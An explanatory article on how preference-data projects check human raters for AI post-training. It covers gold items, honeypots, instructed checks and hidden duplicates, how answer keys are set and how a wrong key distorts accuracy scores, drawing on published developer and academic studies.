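# Gold items, honeypots and hidden duplicates for checking preference raters

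## What planted items are and what they measure

Companies that build AI assistants rely on paid raters to compare responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, together called a comparison pair, and records which response is better. Raters work through a queue of these pairs on a website. Their choices become part of the data for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text and shapes how the model responds to requests.

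*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters compared pairs of responses for NVIDIA. They graded each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and the published dataset contains 40,476 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons from five countries for Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

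Developers use the labels to train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then score the assistant's answers with the reward model and adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. A rater's habits can therefore affect how the assistant answers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters in an earlier project often gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought average, and that the quality of the trained models reflected this.

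A single label reveals very little about how the rater chose it. A rater who spent four minutes checking both responses and one who clicked at random can submit the same label, and often there is no second rater's label to compare it with. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison for its summarisation work, so that it could get through more comparisons. Projects therefore plant items, which are pairs added to the queue to check the rater. The share of planted items in the queue is called the seeding rate.

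### Four kinds of planted item

A gold item is a comparison pair whose accepted answer the project fixed before the rater saw the pair. For example, a prompt might ask how many minutes there are in three and a half hours. One response answers 210, and the other answers 230 at greater length and with tidy working. The accepted answer is the first response. Gold items don't have to be secret. Many projects use them openly during training, where the rater chooses and then sees the accepted answer with an explanation.

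A honeypot is a gold item that the rater is not told is a test. For example, the prompt might ask for a vegetarian dinner for four. One response is a plain lentil curry with quantities; the other is better written and more appetising, but calls for chicken stock. The pair appears between two ordinary ones, in the same layout, and a rater who skims will probably choose the recipe with chicken stock. Usage of the term varies. In its *Honeypot overview*, the labelling platform Kili Technology uses it for the trusted reference label that its software compares with a person's answer.

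An instructed check is cruder because it tests only whether raters read the responses. For example, the prompt asks for a bakery name, the first response suggests "Crumb and Co.", and the second starts like a suggestion but then tells the reader to select the second response and mark it "much better". Anyone who reads to the end passes, even if they are bad at judging AI responses.

A hidden duplicate is a pair that the same rater sees twice without being told. For example, a rater might compare two birthday messages for a grandmother, one warm and plain and the other a rhyming joke, on Tuesday and again on Thursday. The project then checks whether the preference held, which doesn't require anyone to decide which response is right. In an order-swapped duplicate, the two responses change sides the second time. This catches raters who always click the left-hand response, because they agree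 with themselves on every unswapped duplicate but on none of the swapped ones.

Reports on data quality often discuss planted items alongside overlap, a separate method in which the project gives the same pair to several raters and measures how much they agree. Both carelessness and honest differences in taste lower agreement.

### Accuracy and consistency

Gold accuracy is the share of gold items on which the rater gives the accepted answer. Someone else chose those answers, so the measure can be no better than the answer key. Self-consistency is the share of hidden duplicates on which the rater prefers the same response both times. Because duplicates compare raters with their own earlier choices, nobody has to write a key, which makes them attractive where judgments depend on taste. However, a rater who follows a silly rule, such as always preferring the longer response, can score perfectly,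 even when the order of the responses is swapped.

With two options and no ties, coin-flipping gives about 50% on either measure, but the chance level depends on the design. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in formal mathematical proofs, showed raters 12 pairs three times each and counted how many of the 36 answers matched the rater's own majority choice, after correcting for order. One rater matched 28 times (78%), but random clicking would average 27. The three raters kept in the study matched 33 to 35 times. The researchers built this screen only after computing their first results, which is a weakness in an exclusion rule, but the low-scoring rater had also spent a median of about seven seconds on material designed for 90 to 120 seconds of reading.

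Both scores depend on two unobserved quantities. The first is the pair's preference probability, p, which is the chance that a careful judgment favours the first response. A p near one half means a close call. The second is the rater's commitment level, η, which is the share of items they judge with care. The rest are treated as coin flips. Repeated reversals on duplicates could come from a low η or from pairs with p near one half, and the self-consistency rate alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

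Reading the two scores together helps somewhat.

| Pattern | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Accurate and consistent | Careful work in line with the guidelines. Possibly a rater who recognises planted items and saves the care for them. |
| Consistent but at odds with the gold | A settled taste, or a settled reading of the guidelines, that differs from the key; a mechanical rule such as "longer is better"; a scale read backwards; a wrong key. |
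| Inconsistent but passing easy gold | Attention that catches blatant errors and runs out on subtler differences; or full attention, with duplicates that happen to be close calls. |
| Neither accurate nor consistent | Random clicking; guidelines or a language the rater does not understand; exhaustion; a fault in the interface. |

A manager who acts on accuracy alone can do the most damage in the second row. A rater who has the scale backwards will score near zero on gold and near 100% on duplicates, and a two-minute conversation fixes it. A nurse who keeps rejecting the accepted answer on medical prompts may be the only person in the project who has noticed that the key is wrong. A rater who mechanically picks the longer response won't necessarily appear in this row, because if the longer response is the accepted one in most gold items, that rater will seem careful.

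The third row follows partly from how people choose gold. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), an academic study of preference data, argues that gold items should have certain answers, because when opinion on a pair splits evenly, nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. This is sound, but it favours easy items. The researchers also want gold to follow the same distribution as the live items, and the two requirements conflict when most live pairs are close. A rater can then get every gold item right but judge duplicates inconsistently without having done anything wrong.

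### Where the methods came from

Known-answer questions come from crowdsourcing, which means farming out small tasks online to large numbers of people. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty of quality control to the crowd itself, whose members typically have unknown and very diverse abilities and interests. Mixing in questions with known answers became a standard response. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) counts this among the fundamental and widely used controls, and cites work by Oleson and colleagues on generating gold questions by program, so that a project can have more of them at no extra cost. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) also calls embedded gold items and attention checks fairly common where the nature of the task allows them. They fit easily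 into a task like labelling pictures of dogs, but not into one like comparing two birthday messages.

Some projects have used hidden test questions even for matters of judgment. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), researchers asked people how good arguments were, and made at least a fifth of each person's questions hidden tests. They alerted people who failed one and removed those who failed more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

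Repeated items have a longer history in survey research and psychological testing, where asking the same person the same question twice is used to measure test-retest reliability. *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (2015) used both repeated and gold items. Each participant rated 43 test images. Five of these appeared twice, and another five came from an existing laboratory database and served as gold. The researchers rejected anyone whose two ratings of the same image differed by more than a threshold on at least three of the five repeats. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), researchers added a few already graded submissions to later batches, keeping the number low so that graders would not notice. With only two grades per repeated submission, they could not use the usual agreement statistics, so they used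 the distance between the grades.

### What AI developers have disclosed

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the fullest account from a developer, and one of the oldest. OpenAI left quality control to Scale AI, a company that supplies labelling work. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected a large set of "benchmark" items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items, which worked as honeypots, into the real ones it gave freelancers. Scale kept a running estimate of each freelancer's performance, used it to set the chance that they would see a benchmark item, and filtered out people who did badly. The benchmark items blended in while they and the real items came from the same model, but they became easier to spot as training changed the model's output. The method also cost money, because OpenAI did not use the answers to quality-control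 questions in its experiments, and for a short training run these could easily outnumber the labels it did use.

OpenAI's researchers then checked the result by labelling a sample themselves. Raters had to pick the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. On summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38%, while two researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. The margins of error are wide (five points on the last two figures), but the pattern is consistent with raters partly sharing a standard that differed from the researchers'. Scale's benchmark was unlikely to catch this because its answer key came from trusted raters, though Scale did sometimes compare labels with a small number from the researchers.

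OpenAI changed its approach for the 2020 summarisation project. It hired about 80 contractors at an hourly wage, trained them on shared examples, and kept those who met a minimum for speed and agreement with the researchers. Once work began, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers occasionally did the task too. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the best-measured subset; researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, or about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. To watch for drift, OpenAI included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred one source. This measures the workforce over time but cannot show whether any one rater is consistent. The project's account of its data collection does not mention showing any pair to the same rater twice. The project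 also found that leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

Later OpenAI papers describe other controls. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often criticised the first one's work, and the first could reply. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that searches the web, OpenAI surveyed its contractors about the shortcuts they had found. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a hiring test in which candidates ranked model outputs and flagged sensitive text. OpenAI used its researchers' answers as the gold standard for this test, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The paper's appendix on human data describes no planted items in the work raters did after they were hired.

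NVIDIA's disclosures are more recent and less specific. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others or whom it deemed "untrusted". NVIDIA does not explain how raters came to be deemed untrusted. For the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues credit part of their high agreement to quality control that filtered out under-performing raters, but their description of the dataset does not say how this was done. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They calculated it after keeping only the three most compatible judgments on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, so it does not show how reliable individual raters were.

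The best evidence on the other large developers is indirect. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the latest of them from August 2025. He found that the form of the annotation task was mostly well described, but he found little on how companies select and train raters. He also criticises recent work for not disclosing how it collects human feedback. None of his ten questions was about planted items, so his survey does not show whether these companies use them.

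Labelling platforms fill a little of the gap. Kili Technology documents a feature that automatically scores each submitted label against the reference and shows the results to project administrators and team managers. Customers can therefore buy honeypots ready-made, but the overview gives no figures on how many do or on whether the scores predict good labels. Academic studies are better evidence on whether the checks work because they publish their designs and error counts, though many of their participants judged photographs, proofs or student programs. Developers may also leave out these checks from their reports simply because a vendor handled them. OpenAI's 2019 paper describes how Scale screened its freelancers, but notes that customers don't see these details.

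## Deciding the right answer to a subjective comparison

The developer or its vendor has to decide the accepted answers before raters see the items. Arithmetic settles the pair about the minutes in three and a half hours, but there is no comparable method for choosing between the two birthday messages. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting preferences from ordinary users of language models, notes that true labels for preference data often don't exist.

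The accepted answer to a subjective pair is either a prediction that nearly every careful person would choose that response, or the project's ruling that raters should prefer it whatever they would choose on their own. The prediction is wrong if careful people disagree about the pair. A ruling doesn't work as a check on raters if nobody explained it to them.

### Expert consensus and near-unanimity

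The obvious way to get an answer key is to ask people the project trusts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI did this when it built a family of reward models. Each pair of responses came with notes that a language model had drafted and human annotators had corrected. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult other AI tools but had to make the final judgment themselves.

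The checking seems to have mattered. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the company trained a reward model on each set. From a baseline of 71.0, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points with the notes, and by 3.2 points with the full protocol. This was a single round of labelling, and benchmark scores measure only indirectly whether a label is right. Still, the result is a reason to distrust an answer key that experts produced by reading two responses and picking one.

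Experts also disagree. OpenAI's researchers agreed on nearly all their summary comparisons only where they had discussed them, and raters who weren't in such a discussion can't be expected to share its conclusions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' scores about 70% of the time, and AI annotators' scores about 64%. If that 70% figure carries over to comparison pairs, a conscientious rater could fail three in ten gold items when experts set the answers without first removing the doubtful items.

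It is better to have experts choose the pairs as well as answer them. Each expert labels alone, and only pairs on which they all agree become gold. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences only when appropriate, kept only items on which three annotators agreed without seeing the intended labels. It dropped some cases involving a distinctive formatting style, which some people might find readable and others out of place in formal writing.

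Three matching votes are weak evidence of agreement, though. If careful people split evenly on a pair, three of them will still agree a quarter of the time. If they split 70 to 30, three will agree 37% of the time. Requiring at least nine matching votes out of ten cuts those figures to about 2% and 15%. Allowing one dissenting vote makes sense because some votes will be careless. If one vote in five is a coin flip, a pair on which every careful person agrees will get ten matching votes only 35% of the time, but at least nine about 74% of the time.

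These calculations assume that votes are independent, but people from the same office or country may not vote independently. Even a unanimous vote will produce a wrong key if all ten people trust a confident but mistaken response, so pairs whose right answer depends on a fact need fact-checking regardless of the vote.

Panels of AI models are cheaper, but similar overall results can hide disagreements with humans on individual pairs. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers pooled the judgments of three models on 100 pairs and compared them with human choices. The panel preferred the larger of two competing models 66% of the time and humans did so 63% of the time, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports 80.2% agreement between a panel and human evaluators overall, but only 43.8% on the subset where the researchers suspected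 an AI judge of unfairly favouring its own output. They acknowledge that the panel has difficulty with ambiguous cases. A panel like this could help sort out easy pairs before people look at them, but it shouldn't make the final decision on hard ones.

### Guidelines that settle the pair

A project doesn't need to poll anyone if its written guidelines already determine which response is better. Suppose a user asks for a recipe without meat, and the guidelines put stated dietary restrictions above presentation. A plain recipe for lentil curry then beats a better-written recipe that uses chicken stock. A rater who would rather eat the second dish can still see why the first is the accepted answer.

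Safety comparisons often have a clear right answer. In one pair from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, printed in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a user asks for the home address of a company chairman. One response gives a street address, and the other says that no home address is public and gives the company's address instead. Under a rule to choose the safer response, the second is fairly clearly right. The rule is less helpful for another pair in the dataset, in which a user wants to shame a political opponent during a debate. Both responses help the user, one by recommending quoting the opponent's own words and the other by also suggesting researching little-known information to embarrass them. The first is probably safer, but that is a judgment of degree.

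Guideline-based gold items are easy to defend because a project can show raters who fail an item the exact sentence that decided it. Raters who object can dispute the guideline, which is more productive than arguing about taste. But these items test whether raters know and apply the rules, not whether their preferences resemble those of the people who will use the assistant. They also work only if the guidelines specify which requirements take priority. If one response contains a small factual error and the other ignores a requested word limit, a guideline that requires both accuracy and instruction-following doesn't determine which response is better.

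### Responses damaged on purpose

Project staff can also copy a response and deliberately make the copy worse, so they know the original is better.

People who evaluate machine translation have used deliberately damaged translations to check raters for years. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes using artificially degraded translations, called "bad references", to identify unreliable crowd workers. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used the technique on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers scored translations in batches of 100, of which about 20 were quality-control items. Some were exact repeats, and others were copies with random words replaced. A reliable worker should score a damaged copy lower than the original, by more than their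 scores vary between exact repeats. Only 42 of the 225 workers who read the translations and 48 of the 242 who listened to them passed this test.

The same experiment shows the risk of basing an answer key on reputation. The researchers had included a human translation among the machine ones and expected it to come top, but it came last in both versions. Workers were judging each translation against a second human translation, which the researchers suggest favours literal wording. A project that had treated the human translation as the right answer would have failed many of its workers for disagreeing.

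The assumption is getting weaker for professional judges too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at three language pairs from a 2024 translation competition in which annotators had marked errors in both human and machine translations. No human translation ranked first in any of the three. In the 2022 to 2024 competitions, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of human-translated segments, depending on the languages.

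Damaging a copy avoids this problem because the copy keeps every flaw of the original and adds one. Kim and colleagues made seven kinds of damaged translation and showed native speakers 300 pairs of clean and damaged translations in each of three languages, together with the source text. The speakers preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Some of the damage was crude, such as scrambled letters or a sentence in the wrong language. Other changes were much harder to spot, such as adding or removing a negation to reverse a statement, or replacing a painter's name with that of a more famous painter. Those sentences still read well, so raters can catch the errors only by checking the source. An equivalent for AI responses might be a changed date, or a summary that reverses the document's conclusion.

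The method covers only some of the ways a response can be worse. Kim and colleagues left out style because it can't be checked against the source, and their seven types matched a median of 37.6% of the errors that annotators had marked in real human translations. A rater who catches swapped names may still be poor at telling a helpful explanation from a muddled one. In *Play Favorites*, an Amazon Web Services study of AI judges, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used damaged AI responses as attention checks and kept them separate from a gold set labelled by a more expert team, which seems sensible. The annotators averaged 91% accuracy on the gold set, but the ratings were heavily skewed, so someone who always gave the most common rating would often have been right too.

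A technically correct answer key can also fail raters for missing a difference too small to perceive. This can happen in MUSHRA, a listening test defined in the ITU's international standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners score several versions of a short recording, including the unprocessed original, which is not identified, and copies from which a filter has removed the higher frequencies. The standard excludes any listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of recordings, or who scores the less heavily filtered copy above 90 on more than 15% of recordings. But AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* points out that when another version sounds almost the same as the original, listeners may give that version the 100 and mark the original down. Raters could fail in the same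 way when comparing two AI responses that differ by only one adjective.

### Selection by reward-model certainty

It takes a lot of labour to write damaged pairs or convene experts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing gold from the pairs that are already waiting for labels. A reward model estimates the probability P that people would prefer the first response, and the project calculates how far that estimate is from an even split:

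c = |P − 1/2|

A pair with P = 0.98 has a certainty of 0.48, and so does a pair with P = 0.02, where the model favours the second response just as strongly. A pair with P = 0.55 has a certainty of only 0.05. The project ranks all the pairs by certainty, keeps as many of the top ones as it needs, and has human experts discard any that look doubtful. The items resemble the rest of the work because they come from the live queue.

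The researchers tested the idea by measuring how often the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 agreed with the existing labels in six preference datasets. On most of the datasets, agreement exceeded 90% for the 10% of pairs where the model's confidence was highest. Agreement was lower for the half with the highest confidence, and lower still for all pairs. Two smaller reward models showed a similar pattern.

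This is decent evidence that certainty helps identify easier pairs, but not all the labels were human preferences. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers dropped pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and counted the safe response as the preferred one. They also removed ties from a set of votes by chatbot users. These exclusions make agreement easier to reach. Even at 90% agreement, one answer in ten would be in doubt until the experts had screened the pairs, though the dataset's label may be wrong in some of those cases.

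A more serious worry is that the reward model may be confident for the wrong reasons. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on RM-Bench, which measures whether reward models can judge substance when the style of the responses varies. The model chose the right response 88.9% of the time in the easiest condition and 42.1% in the hardest, which is worse than guessing. On another benchmark, PPE Preference, it agreed with human choices only 63.6% of the time. If style sways the model, it may be most confident about some pairs simply because one response is much better presented. A rater who always picks the more polished response would then do well on the gold items, as might one who asks an AI system with a similar bias.

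Newer reward models do better. One that Liu and colleagues released in 2025 scored 86.5% in the hardest condition. The choice of model therefore matters. Human screening matters too, and screeners should judge each pair without seeing the reward model's answer, or they may accept a plausible mistake.

### What a wrong key does to the scores

Whichever method a project uses, some accepted answers will be wrong. Suppose a rater picks the truly better response with probability a, and the key is wrong on a share e of the gold items. The rater matches the key by being right where it is right, or by being wrong where it is wrong:

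measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

This equals e + a(1 − 2e), so the difference between any two raters shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size.

| Share of wrong gold (e) | Rater with true accuracy 0.90 | Rater with true accuracy 0.70 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 20 points |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 18 points |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 16 points |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 12 points |

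The loss of four points at e = 0.10 means the project would need nearly twice as many gold items to tell these two raters apart as confidently as before. A pass mark of 85% also becomes much harsher, because a rater would need a true accuracy of about 94% to reach it on average. Even a rater who never makes a mistake would score 90% on average.

If a project knows e, the share of gold labels that are wrong, it can correct a rater's measured accuracy m by calculating (m − e)/(1 − 2e). It can estimate e by having a second group of experts label a random sample of the gold without seeing the key. When e is above one half, more accurate raters get lower scores. The panel in *Breaking the Mirror* matched humans on 43.8% of the contested pairs. If the humans were right, a project using the panel's labels as gold would give a rater with a true accuracy of 90% a score of about 45%, and a rater with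 a true accuracy of 70% a score of about 48%.

The formula assumes that a rater's mistakes are independent of mistakes in the key, which is optimistic. Suppose 10 of 100 gold items have the wrong answer because the person who wrote the key favored long responses too much. In 60 of the other 90, the longer response is better. A rater who always picks the longer response is right 60% of the time, so the formula predicts a score of 58%. The actual score is 70%, because this rater also matches the key on all ten wrong items. Random errors in the key bring the scores of good and bad raters closer together, but a bias shared by the key and a rater can rank that rater above more accurate ones.

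### Certain items and close ones

Researchers favour items with high certainty because, under the coin-flip model of carelessness, these items best separate careful raters from careless ones. On a pair with preference probability p, a rater with commitment level η chooses the first response with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2, or 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). Suppose the first response is the accepted answer. If p is 0.99, a fully careful rater passes 99% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If p is 0.60, the careful rater passes only 60% of the time, ten points more than the coin-flipper. The gap is always p − 1/2, which the certainty score c estimates.

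However, inattentive people usually skim rather than answer at random, and a skimmer will notice that one response is rude or in the wrong language. An item that nobody could get wrong therefore shows only that the rater was paying minimal attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives examples of pairs with uncertain answers, and real queues contain many like them. One pair is two similar histories of the bed. Another is two lists of tips for getting the most out of a seminar, both of which advise taking notes and following up with people afterwards. A gold answer for either pair would mostly reflect the taste of the person who wrote the answer key.

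Close items are also unfair to raters with minority tastes, and average failure rates hide this. If p is 0.60 because four people in ten like a fuller style, those four will fail almost every item of that kind, so a project that dismisses people for failing gold would lose them first. Items with a near-certain answer avoid this problem, but they can't test the judgments on which people differ.

The dilemma is less severe than it seems, because p describes careful judgment, and the answer to a pair can be certain without being obvious. The swapped names in Kim and colleagues' translations are an example. Readers who check the source will be sure of the answer, but those who don't may notice nothing wrong. Items like this can separate careful raters from skimmers without penalising anyone's taste. They work for facts, instructions and reasoning, but not for the birthday messages.

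How close a pair is can also depend on how the project asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people from a graduate computer science course rated the responses in 720 pairs of AI responses one at a time and, on another occasion, compared them directly. Two people judged each pair, and the pairs on which they strongly disagreed in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same pairs. Some of that difference is surely chance, given so few judges per pair, but it suggests that experts should set gold answers using the same question and scale as the raters.

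### Accepting more than one answer

If a close pair has no single right answer, the simplest change is to accept "no preference" as well as the expected choice. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's direct comparisons, two people gave the same answer 59% of the time. Agreement rose to 81% when it also included pairs on which either person had no preference. These figures describe agreement between raters, but applying the same leniency to gold items would avoid penalizing many honest differences. It would also give a perfect score to anyone who chose "no preference" every time, so a project that accepts that answer should track how often each rater gives it.

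If the scale records the strength of a preference, the project can accept a range of answers. For the two histories of the bed, it could accept anything except "much better" in either direction, so a rater who slightly prefers one would still pass. For a pair with a clear winner, it could accept both "better" and "much better". Dsouza and Kovatchev put the choices on a five-point scale from −2 to +2 and called a pair ambiguous if two people's choices were at least three points apart. Leaving out these pairs, which made up 13% of the total, raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. A modest tolerance would therefore cover most disagreements.

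*Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) used a similar band when checking translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The researchers included mismatched sentence pairs and accepted any score up to 34 out of 100 for these. On their scale, scores in that range meant the translation had lost significant parts of the meaning, or all of it.

Tolerance makes an item easier to pass by luck. On a six-step scale, someone clicking at random picks the exact answer one time in six. Allowing a step on either side raises that to one in three at the ends of the scale and one in two elsewhere, so projects should work out the chance score for each item before they set a pass mark. In the middle of the scale, allowing a step on either side also means accepting a preference for the wrong response.

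The most ambitious option is to score raters against the distribution of answers from a large panel. An easy way to do this is to give raters credit equal to the share of the panel that agreed with them, but this would teach them to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. On pairs that split the panel 70 to 30, a rater who always guesses the majority view averages 0.70 per item, while one who answers honestly and differs from the majority as often as panel members do averages 0.58.

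A better way is to score each answer by how much more likely a coin-flipper is to give it than a careful rater. On a pair with p = 0.99, a coin-flipper gives the unpopular answer half the time and a careful rater 1% of the time, so the coin-flipper is 50 times as likely to give it. The ratio falls to 1.25 if p is 0.60, and if p is 0.50 both are equally likely to give that answer. Legitimate dissent on close pairs then lowers a rater's score very little. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses a statistical method that finds the level of care that best explains a rater's answers, and under the paper's coin-flip model this method would weight items in the same way. The researchers tested it only with near-certain gold, though, so it is unclear how well the weighting works on close pairs.

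It also requires a good estimate of p for every item. If ten people split six to four, the true p could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Even with a good estimate, a single p models the minority as people who happened to answer differently that day, so it doesn't account for someone who is in the minority on every question of style.

### Finding and retiring a bad gold item

A project will find many mistakes in the answer key if it looks at raters' results by item as well as by person. The first step is to identify the raters who do well on all the gold items except the suspect one. If the key is wrong on that item, including it would lower the scores of the raters best placed to reveal the mistake.

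The ITU standard's rule of thumb is that if more than 25% of listeners score the moderately filtered recording above 90, the filter may not have made an audible difference, and nobody should be excluded because of that recording. The same 25% threshold works reasonably well for comparison pairs. If 20 reliable raters each have a 10% chance of getting a valid item wrong, more than 25% of them (six or more) will do so only about 1% of the time. A bank of 200 valid items would still produce about two false alarms, so an item that crosses the threshold should be paused and reviewed, but not automatically deleted.

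The reviewer can use the pattern of answers to judge why raters reject the accepted answer. If reliable raters mostly reject it while weaker raters choose it, the key is probably wrong, perhaps because the accepted response contains an error that takes effort to find. An even split among the reliable raters suggests that the two responses are close in quality. If one group rejects the answer and everyone else accepts it, the group may know something the others don't, as with the nurse and the medical prompts, or it may have received an old version of the guidelines.

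Someone who didn't write the key should then judge the pair without seeing the accepted answer, and only afterwards read any reasons the raters gave. For unusual scores, the ITU standard similarly recommends looking for technical faults and asking the listener whether the score reflected their real opinion. If the key was wrong, the project can correct it. If the pair was close, the project can retire it or switch it to a more tolerant scoring rule. If the guidelines didn't cover the case, the project needs to add a sentence that does before anyone uses the item again. In each case, the project should recalculate the scores of everyone who saw the item, including those who passed.

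This procedure can miss a bias in the answer key. If most of the key favours long responses, raters who also favour them will look reliable and won't object. A regular review should therefore include some items that almost everyone passes. It should also check whether the supposedly reliable raters do equally well on items whose answers anyone can verify, such as the one about the minutes in three and a half hours.

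## Writing, hiding and placing gold items

Gold items are of little use, even with a perfect answer key, if raters can tell which items are tests and save their effort for those. A project therefore needs to make gold items look like live ones, cover every kind of task the rater does, and place them unpredictably in the queue. It also needs to decide how many to plant and remove their answers before anyone trains a model on the labels.

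### Matching the live items

The easiest way to get a realistic gold item is to take a real item from the queue and establish its correct answer. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how the health AI company Qure.ai does this. Its annotators transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, then extract facts from them. A call counts as gold once trusted people, such as doctors or the most senior annotator, have done all three tasks on it. Nobody has to invent test calls, and the number of gold calls grows as the trusted people work.

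Staff who write or damage responses should compare the results with a sample of live pairs. The prompts and responses should be about as long as those in live pairs and cover the same topics and languages, and the responses should come from the same models. A project should replace its gold when it switches models, or the old items will stand out as Scale's did. If a newer model wrote most of the accepted responses, raters may simply learn to recognise its style. The page should also look the same, with the same buttons and request for a written reason.

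Before using gold items, a project team can test whether they can be told apart from live ones. The team mixes 50 gold items with 50 live ones and asks a few colleagues who haven't seen them to pick out the gold. Someone guessing will classify about 50 of the 100 correctly, and rarely more than 60.

Gold items should also take about as much effort to check as live work. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a crowdsourcing study, found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on relatively hard tasks, but that the two groups differed very little on easy ones. Annotators in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' final dataset averaged over 97% on the damaged responses used as attention checks. That figure overstates how well the original workforce did, because the researchers had removed people who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work.

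Another option is to ask a factual question about the responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences between AI responses containing advertisements, used two checks with verifiable answers. One asked which version placed the advertisement earlier. Raters had to look at both responses to answer, and the researchers didn't have to settle matters of taste. But such a question stands out from preference questions, so it mostly tests reading.

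### Realistic gold against instructed checks

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports an experiment on whether realistic gold items work better than instructed checks. The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person picked the safer response in nine pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, two of which were gold items.

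For 45 people, the gold items were the two pairs from the dataset's test set where a reward model's confidence was highest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt, saying that this was an attention check and which response to select. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 for getting both gold items right. The task description told both groups that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other items.

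The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, using the dataset's existing labels as the right answers.

| Type of gold | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold separated the better raters from the worse ones by a wider margin, as the researchers had predicted. But with only seven pairs, each answer accounts for 14.3 points of a rater's score, so the gaps are about 0.8 and 0.5 of an answer per rater. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, or less than a third of an answer.

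The paper marks the size of each group on its charts but gives no significance test. By a rough calculation for 90 people, if about half of each arm passed, the margin of error on the 4.1-point difference would be around ten points either way, and a less even split would make it wider. The 11.1-point gap is better supported, with a margin of about seven points under the same assumption. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people who miss realistic gold items do worse work, but very weak evidence that realistic gold items work better than instructed checks.

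The instructed checks also had a flaw. In one of the two, as printed in the appendix, raters must select a response that recommends posting hurtful comments about a former partner, even though the task is to pick the safer response. In the other, the response they must select is also the safer one, so a rater who missed the instruction could still pass by doing the normal task correctly.

The researchers suggest that realistic gold may also encourage more careful behaviour. Such an effect would raise accuracy across the whole arm, so comparing people who passed with people who failed can't show it. The setting was also much easier than a real queue, because the seven other pairs had fairly clear answers and the job ended after nine items. For actual monitoring, the paper recommends a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred.

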